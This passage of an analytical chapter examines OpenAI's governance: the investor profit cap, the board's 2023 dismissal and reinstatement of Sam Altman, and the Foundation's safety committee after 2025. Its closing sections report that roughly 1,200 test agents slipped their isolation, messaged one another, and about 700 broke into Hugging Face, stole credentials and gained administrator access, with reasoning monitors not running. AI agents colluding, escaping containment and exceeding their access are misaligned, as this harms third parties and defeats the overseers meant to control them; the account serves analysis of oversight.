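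The chapter concludes that PBC status would probably not have prevented the drift it sees at OpenAI, though it acknowledges that its account of events there is partly speculative. It considers giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when accidents happen. But such awards typically pay out after three years, while the worst harms may take much longer to appear, and recruits would not accept a much longer wait. A developer could also pay its staff in cash, perhaps raised through low-interest loans that convert into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing owners would then lose part of their stake if they pushed the company off course. But lenders willing to accept low returns for the public's sake have offered far less money than the industry needs.

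## Did capping investors' returns change OpenAI's incentives?

Public benefit corporation status does not limit what investors can earn. OpenAI adopted such a limit in 2019, when it believed it needed more money than donors would give. Altman explained the cap the following year by saying that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain quoted that remark when it opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

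### The terms

OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower as the company made progress.

OpenAI supported the cap with restrictions on the nonprofit's directors. Only a minority could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to avoid a race by merging with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing.

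The other limit concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company would not license even those if doing so went against its mission.

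A cap on Microsoft's stake would not limit what Microsoft earned by putting OpenAI's models into its own products. Excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence would at least have kept the most valuable technology out of those products.

### Why weaker claims on profit might help

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explains why a founder might choose to give up profit. In its model, customers pay in advance for something whose quality no court can verify, such as child care, and the founder then decides how good to make it. Cutting quality saves money but hurts the founder personally, such as by damaging their reputation or troubling their conscience.

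Let c′ be the cash saved by cutting one more unit of quality, and b the personal cost of doing so. The founder of an ordinary company cuts quality until c′ = b. The founder of a nonprofit can't take the profit home and can spend it only on comforts such as better offices or longer holidays. If a dollar of comforts is worth d dollars to the founder, with d below 1, the cutting stops sooner, at

d × c′ = b

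Suppose a nursing home could save $100,000 by hiring less competent staff, and its founder would mind the drop in quality as much as losing $60,000. A for-profit founder would make the cut and come out $40,000 ahead. If d is one half, a nonprofit's founder would get only $50,000 worth of comforts from the saving, which is less than $60,000, and so would keep the better staff. Glaeser and Shleifer cite Burton Weisbrod's finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit ones did.

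The argument may not fully apply to AI, even though safety testing is also hard for outsiders to check. In the economic model, even a selfish founder may choose to start a nonprofit because customers will pay it more. But many of the people an AI model could harm are not customers, so they don't pay the developer to be careful.

A cap also works differently from nonprofit status. The nonprofit's founder values every dollar of profit at less than a dollar, while a capped investor values each dollar in full up to the cap and further dollars at nothing (in the formula, d is 1 below the cap and 0 above it). The cap therefore weakens the profit motive only for outcomes that would take the investor past it.

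### An investor with a $100 billion cap

Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a developer under a cap of 100 times the investment. The probabilities here are invented.

| Final value of the stake | Probability | Adds to expected return, no cap | Adds to expected return, with cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | 90% | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $50 billion | 9% | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
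| $1,000 billion | 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | 100% | $19 billion | $10 billion |

The cap takes away nearly half of the expected return, and the whole difference comes from the 1% case.

Suppose the developer could adopt a reckless strategy that doubles the chance of the top result to 2% but adds a 30% chance that the stake becomes worthless. Both increases come out of the 90%. The strategy raises the investor's expected return from $19 billion to about $27.5 billion without a cap, but lowers it from $10 billion to about $9.5 billion with one. The investor therefore favours the gamble if returns are uncapped and opposes it if they are capped.

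The cap does not reduce investors' incentive to beat competitors when the possible returns do not exceed it. If releasing a model three months early raises the chance of the $50 billion result from 9% to 12%, and lowers the chance of the $5 billion result by the same amount, the investor's expected return rises by $1.35 billion with or without the cap. When OpenAI announced the structure in 2019, TechCrunch pointed out that the cap would not affect someone who invested $10 million until the investment had returned $1 billion. Employees had caps too, but those who planned to sell shares within a year or two would still have wanted the company to look like the leader when they sold.

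The cap can even discourage caution. If extra testing raised the chance of the top result by 0.2 percentage points, it would be worth about $2 billion to an uncapped investor but only $190 million to a capped one. An investor whose share of the cost was $500 million would support the testing only without a cap.

The nonprofit receives the $900 billion above the cap. In the example, the reckless strategy doubles the nonprofit's expected share from $9 billion to $18 billion. Its directors could not keep the money, but directors who wanted as much as possible for charity would have had a financial reason to approve that strategy. The design therefore relied on directors caring more about the danger than about how much the nonprofit received.

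A fixed cap also shortens the decision horizon of investors close to their limit. An investor who is sure of reaching a $100 billion cap gains nothing from further growth and would like the money soon. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 billion is worth $62 billion today if it arrives in five years and $47 billion if it arrives in eight. An ordinary shareholder might accept the extra three years if the company kept growing, but an investor already at the cap would not.

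### How the cap loosened

The multiples did fall at first. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post, quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", and interprets the remark as being about new investments. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fits this. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money.

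But the target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Musk's lawyer pointed out that the 20% increases alone would more than double the target in under four years. Ten of them would take it to about $570 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the investment was risky and, according to GeekWire, could just as easily have returned nothing.

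The yearly increase removed the reason for impatience described above. An investor who discounts at 10% and whose target grows by 20% a year loses nothing by waiting, provided OpenAI can eventually pay.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 terms OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion to meet all holders' targets before the nonprofit received any of the excess. The nonprofit's target made up only $6.08 billion of that. If every holder's target rose by 20% a year, the total would reach about $1.7 trillion after ten increases. Each year of delay would therefore have reduced the nonprofit's likely share, giving it a financial reason to hurry at the same time as investors lost theirs.

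Musk testified that whether a cap was acceptable "depends on how high the cap is", and that with a "super high" one OpenAI was "really a for-profit", according to Fortune (2026). By that test, Microsoft's original multiple of seven was much stricter than the better-known multiple of 100. The annual increase weakened the cap more than the starting multiple did, because the limit could keep rising as the company grew.

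The AGI exclusion weakened in a similar way. Willison cites a report by The Information that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate all the profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Microsoft would have kept its rights until then. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the same deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any with human-level intelligence. In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI clause.

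### Did OpenAI have to remove it?

By September 2024, investors had made removing the cap a condition of investing. OpenAI was raising $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation that depended on changing its structure and lifting the cap, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024). This was three months before OpenAI announced its restructuring plan and six months before SoftBank attached a similar condition to its investment. The article doesn't establish whether the investors or OpenAI's managers first wanted the change.

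In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman defended removing the cap on investors' returns. He wrote that the cap made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. He also said that making OpenAI's services widely available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

Competition makes it harder for a developer to cap investors' returns. An investor who wants to bet on AGI and sees only one serious developer has to accept that developer's cap. If there are several, the investor can buy an uncapped stake in a rival. In the example above, the cap cuts the expected return from $19 billion to $10 billion, so an investor who could get the full $19 billion elsewhere would pay only about half as much for the capped stake.

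Luigi Zingales, whose work with Hart on takeovers came up earlier, rejected this defence. In a passage quoted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, he argued that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain" OpenAI's fundraising. But that multiple applied to the first investors, and Microsoft's was far lower. And if he was right that investors thought the cap too remote to affect what they would pay, it could hardly have affected how much risk they wanted the company to take.

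Lovely's own argument is more persuasive. The caps mattered only if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors had little reason to fight them unless they had come to think this might happen. Microsoft's position supports Lovely. Its stake after the restructuring was worth about $135 billion, while its old target would have stood at about $110 billion after one 20% increase, before inflation. On paper, Microsoft passed its former limit on the day OpenAI abolished it. (A share price is only an estimate of future profits, and the old target was for money actually paid out.)

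OpenAI had always negotiated caps one by one, so it could have offered new investors a higher limit, or none, and kept the old limits for everyone else. The need for new capital therefore doesn't explain why it lifted the caps on existing investors. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, and it lifted Microsoft's cap at least partly to get it. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, a Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the for-profit's capital and held effective approval rights over major transactions.

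Obsolete reports that OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. The nonprofit kept control in the final settlement, though with narrower powers, and SoftBank still paid in full. Investors may therefore have cared more about the cap than about who appointed the directors, or they may have expected those directors to rarely oppose them.

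### What the nonprofit got instead

The cap ended on October 28, 2025. In exchange for its claim on returns above the cap, the nonprofit received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor, the board's chair, emphasised that the nonprofit would have major resources "before AGI arrives". By December 2026 the nonprofit had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

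Critics compare the nonprofit's 26% share with what it could have received under the old terms. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. OpenAI was then considering a stock market listing at $1 trillion. If it had paid out that amount under the 2023 terms, before any increases in the caps, the nonprofit would have received about $730 billion, compared with $260 billion from a 26% share.

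That comparison leaves out the yearly increases. After ten of them, holders would have been owed more than the whole trillion, leaving no excess for the nonprofit. The figures also omit people who invested after 2023, whose caps OpenAI has not published, and the warrant, whose size it has not disclosed. The nonprofit probably gave up a great deal if OpenAI becomes extremely successful quickly, but gained in most other cases.

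The exchange lets investors profit without limit from the 1% case, so the reckless strategy in the example would appeal to them again. It also gives the nonprofit a stake in ordinary commercial success, which it barely had before, and a warrant that rewards very fast growth. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

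No known decision by OpenAI, whether a delay, a refusal or a safety measure, resulted from the cap. The cap might have discouraged extreme gambles without leaving evidence, but while it was in place the company was competing for customers, staff and computing power, and the cap gave investors no reason to hold back in that competition.

Glaeser and Shleifer warned that giving up profit is a credible commitment only if the founder can't later convert the company and collect the money. They also concluded that a very profitable company is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because its founder would be giving up too much. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI left room for conversion by saying that it might update its structure "as the world changes". The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring, but they negotiated conditions instead. Musk sued, and in May 2026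 a jury found that he had waited too long, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments, according to Fortune (2026).

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three end up following the market, partly because AI is so expensive to build. The cap's history fits that conclusion, since OpenAI could limit investors' returns while it needed a few billion dollars and had few rivals for the money, but gave up the limit when it needed far more and investors could go elsewhere.

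## What did OpenAI's nonprofit board achieve before the 2025 restructuring?

No known decision at OpenAI resulted from the profit cap, so any restraint the 2019 structure imposed must have come from the nonprofit's board. The board controlled the company's money and staff, which made it more powerful than the guardians at Ben & Jerry's, who could forbid things but controlled neither. In November 2023 the directors used their greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they had to take him back within days.

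### The powers on paper

A majority of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could add or remove a board member, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023. The board would also decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licence excluded.

The nonprofit's directors owed a duty to the mission alone. Fried and Reiter find no fiduciary duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors, and they quote a notice advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he presented these arrangements as safeguards. He said that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", that it fully controlled the company, and that most of its directors were independent and held no shares.

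OpenAI's nonprofit board was about as insulated from investors as a board can be, but it was small and had shrunk. In March 2019 OpenAI listed eight directors, five of whom did not work for the company. By November 2023 three of those five had left and one outsider had joined, leaving six directors, any four of whom could remove the other two.

### What the directors knew

Much of the evidence about how the board worked comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. They found that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021 and so missed a three-year deadline, according to Ars Technica's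 *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jurors did not decide the merits of Musk's claims, which were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Gulf News, 2026). The trial therefore produced extensive sworn testimony about the board but no ruling on whose account was right.

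Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who joined the board after 2019, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. She told the court she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner concluded Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, who has children with Musk, objected to the lack of notice too, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman misled her on safety review*.

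In Altman's defence, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. But it became the most important release in the company's history, and the directors, who had full legal control, had no chance to consider it first.

The other dispute concerned the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the group's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department, and found that his account differed from Altman's (*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*).

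This is good evidence that Altman misreported the lawyers' advice, but weaker evidence that the model skipped its review. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had described the episode in a memo to other directors. In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he relied on Murati and never spoke to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and later realised that he had not really known whether Altman opposed it.

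Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had released the model without a review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit law, said a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened. Even passing the review might not have meant much. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

Tasha McCauley, another independent director, testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. This is a serious problem for any board meant to protect a mission, because directors can order three more months of testing only if somebody tells them that a model is nearly ready and what the tests have found. The chief executive is usually best placed to tell them, but may want to release the model.

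OpenAI delayed at least one model, GPT-4, which it says it spent six months making safer before releasing it in March 2023. The company may have been showing restraint at its own commercial expense, but there is no public sign that the board asked for the delay.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the new "superalignment" team. Keeping the promise would have been a good sign of a long decision horizon, because the research might take years to produce anything, while OpenAI could have used the same chips to serve ChatGPT's customers immediately.

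The promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, 20% of the July 2023 total would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team did not receive even that much, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left as well, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

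The board had the authority to make managers keep the promise, and Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, sat on it until November 2023. Neither that board nor its successor has published an account of where the computing power went. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he did not blame the broken promise.

### The dismissal, day by day

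Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her.

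Altman also wanted Toner off the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that he misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

The independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora) asked Sutskever for evidence against Altman. He sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions about his removal "disappear".

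At noon on Friday, November 17, 2023, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They expected Brockman to keep his job, but he resigned. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, had only a few minutes' warning. By evening three more people had left, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

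On Saturday, November 18, Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to bring Altman back. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

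That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would accept a merger to avoid a race, and this is the closest it is known to have come to one of that kind.

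On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told staff that dismissing Altman was the "only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever, who had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way", said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

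On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. In March 2024 Altman returned to the board, which also added three experienced executives from large organisations.

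### Why the staff wanted Altman back

The employees had money at stake. The share sale that closed in February 2024 was already in preparation, and its lead buyer was Thrive, one of the investors campaigning for Altman. If the sale went ahead, an employee with stock worth $1 million at the early 2023 valuation could expect about $2.8 million, ignoring any new shares issued in between.

But employees who moved to Microsoft might have left behind shares that were suddenly worth very little. The sale therefore better explains why they wanted Altman back than why they would have left. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft was offering them jobs and the shares looked likely to collapse anyway if the board refused to reinstate him.

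Some employees gave other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to stop the company from falling apart. Murati gave a similar reason, though her role is hard to interpret. She had supplied Sutskever with most or all of the screenshots in his memo, yet during the crisis she texted Altman news and then signed the letter demanding his return. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) thought Murati's testimony mostly made her own story more confusing.

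### Was the dismissal about safety?

The most thorough inquiry into Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 was by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the old board's announcement on November 17 had given its reasons accurately.

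The directors who commissioned this review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and they released only a summary. Both facts are reasons for some caution, but Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

Fried and Reiter, relying on news reports, think safety concerns were at least part of the board's motive for firing Altman. According to Fortune (2026), Toner described at the trial a pattern of behaviour with no single cause, which began to come to a head when Sutskever approached her. Sutskever's memo dealt mostly with Altman's management, but one section concerned what Altman had said about the safety review.

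These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors probably dismissed Altman mainly because they no longer trusted him, including on safety. No witness described a dangerous model that the directors were trying to stop, but they couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't believe what he told them about safety reviews.

The dismissal does not meet the standard of costly restraint, because the board did not delay, limit or refuse anything for safety. The directors also didn't mean to sacrifice much at first. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee the upheaval. By Sunday they knew the company might collapse, but they held out for two more days. That showed they were willing to risk investors' money for what they saw as the mission, though it is much less clear that safety required them to.

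### Why the board backed down

Fried and Reiter blame the structure for the crisis, which they doubt would have happened under normal directors, appointed by people whose money was at risk. They are probably right, since directors who answered to Microsoft and Thrive would have consulted those investors and most likely kept Altman. But that would have left the complaints about his candour unresolved. Whether avoiding the crisis would have been better for the public depends on how justified those complaints were, which no court has decided.

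Fried goes further in his interview with Gioino, saying that the directors seem to have made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed while they and leading safety-minded researchers left. The directors did lose their seats as a result of dismissing Altman. The researchers' departures are harder to attribute to the dismissal, since Sutskever stayed until May 2024 and gave another reason for leaving, and Murati had campaigned for Altman's return. Gioino adds that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their own new company a mission guardian. That may be because they had seen one fail at OpenAI, but founders also have an obvious interest in keeping control.

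The directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they acted within their authority but in a hurry, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". In his memo he suggested people the directors might talk to, but he knew of no discussion about contacting them. Taylor said the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, argues more generally that the safety of the nonprofit's purposes depended on how its directors used their powers.

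Better preparation might have kept Altman's firing from being reversed. The directors could have verified Murati's evidence, secured her public support, explained their reasons to the staff and asked Microsoft to stay neutral. But Sutskever feared that Altman would stop them if he found out, and consulting more people would have made him more likely to find out. The directors would also have been seeking agreement from people they had the legal power to override.

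That supports the explanation in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that Altman returned because of Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. The directors controlled a company whose staff could leave, whose computing power came from Microsoft, and whose next funding round depended on investors who wanted Altman back. They could choose the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for the person they chose.

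Altman's dismissal might have lasted if he had been less popular, or if OpenAI had had more cash, its own data centres and no rival offering jobs to all its staff. The episode suggests that a nonprofit board needs support from staff, or enough money and computing power to survive without those who leave, before it tries to overrule a developer's managers.

### The plan to give up control

The new directors had the same legal powers as the old ones. They strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created a whistleblower hotline and a committee on the mission. But in December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Investors had been asking for a more conventional structure, and this time the board did not resist them.

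OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, even though its board had been ready to give that control up, because state officials had the authority to object. As a charity, the nonprofit answered to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve any such decision. In May 2025, after discussions with them and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

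## Has OpenAI's nonprofit restrained the company since the 2025 restructuring?

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set written conditions for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. OpenAI accepted the conditions, and the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring that turned the company's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

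### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell important assets or issue most other kinds of shares that could vote on directors. The Foundation may give up its special shares, but it must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control.

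Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that this power weakens the Foundation's control. But shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted the 26% of the shares it received in 2025 against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to win. The Foundation would also choose the replacements for any directors they removed.

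This is strong insulation, and the agreements give directors a further reason to use it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation need only balance its mission with stockholders' interests. If OpenAI's directors were deciding whether to test a finished model for three more months, for example, they should give no weight to what shareholders would lose from a cancelled $300 million contract.

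They could still use the frontier argument to approve the release. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it no longer mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that the omission will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The agreements partly address his concern by making safety a separate category of decision, but they don't specify how much danger is acceptable.

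The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 as an advisory group of directors that included Altman, the chief executive whose projects it would review (OpenAI, 2024). Under the agreements, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own rules would allow the release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors.

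The agreements are less clear about what the committee can do before a model is ready for release. They give it oversight of how OpenAI develops models, and "mitigation measures" could include stopping a training run or an internal test. But halting a release is the strongest measure they specify. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee the right to approve safety decisions, and a board resolution from September 2024 defines its authority. OpenAI has published neither document.

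### Two boards with nearly the same members

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's directors for neglecting safety, nine of the ten people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues.

Directors who sit on both boards also have different duties on each. As Foundation directors they serve only the mission, while as company directors they must weigh it against shareholders' returns, except on safety and security. The agreements require them to take annual training on the difference. Not For Private Gain argues that if they become loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors will mean very little.

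The overlap makes it harder for managers to keep the nonprofit's directors uninformed, because the same people run the company's board meetings. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that managers told them too little. But directors who learn about a launch while planning how to sell it may not judge it independently.

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. At the time, there was no public record that it had.

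### The two delays

On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also caused delays, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a September report on OpenAI's first year under the agreements and calls it encouraging.

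Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real power. He gave it under oath, and a formal request suggests that managers would otherwise have released the models sooner. None of the material on the profit cap or the 2023 board comes as close to showing a guardian holding back a product.

But outsiders cannot judge from Kolter's account how much the committee restrained the company. OpenAI has not named the models, explained the requests or said how long the delays lasted. If the committee asked for another week to repeat a failed test, the company may have lost almost nothing, whereas a three-month delay while a rival launched a better model would have been a significant restraint. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they didn't mind giving.

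The delays may also have happened before the restructuring. The committee could already halt releases under the September 2024 resolution, and the agreements preserved that power. If both requests came before October 2025, they show only that the committee worked under the old structure.

Kolter's testimony is a reason to doubt Lévesque's conclusion that OpenAI always ends up following the market. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing two names and four dates, which seems unlikely to harm it now that the models have presumably been released.

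### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code and stole internal credentials. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

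Not For Private Gain assembled the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's disclosures. The company had several chances to stop the tests earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From May 12 | Agents left one another messages on an improvised board | A team noticed in May but did not understand the significance |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a security test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
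| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it and resumed security tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it | OpenAI then realised that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role | It began a review with outside advisers |

Stopping one test in June would probably have disrupted OpenAI's business far less than delaying a finished model, since no customer was waiting for the result. The directors had a duty to ignore shareholders' interests and a committee to enforce that duty, yet the company did not stop the test. Impatience may not be the explanation, since staff who misunderstood the warning signs could have made the same mistake at a company with no investors. But OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally, and it later acknowledged that its monitors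 for reading the agents' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before July. If it did, it failed to stop the tests. Otherwise, it had the same problem as the 2023 board, which depended on managers to tell it when something was wrong. In either case, its clearest power, halting releases, was no help because the agents did the damage during internal testing.

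The incident also exposed a weakness in the running example of the finished model. A developer that delays a release for three months and spends that time testing the model on poorly isolated computers may endanger the public during the delay.

After Hugging Face's public disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI, while its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. An OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report and said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. OpenAI published the report on August 26, alongside an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The committee may have insisted on this openness, but Hugging Face's disclosure also made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent.

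### Who slowed the training in August?

OpenAI did hold back some of its work later that summer. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking abilities. The company said it would expand its safety tests, pause internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

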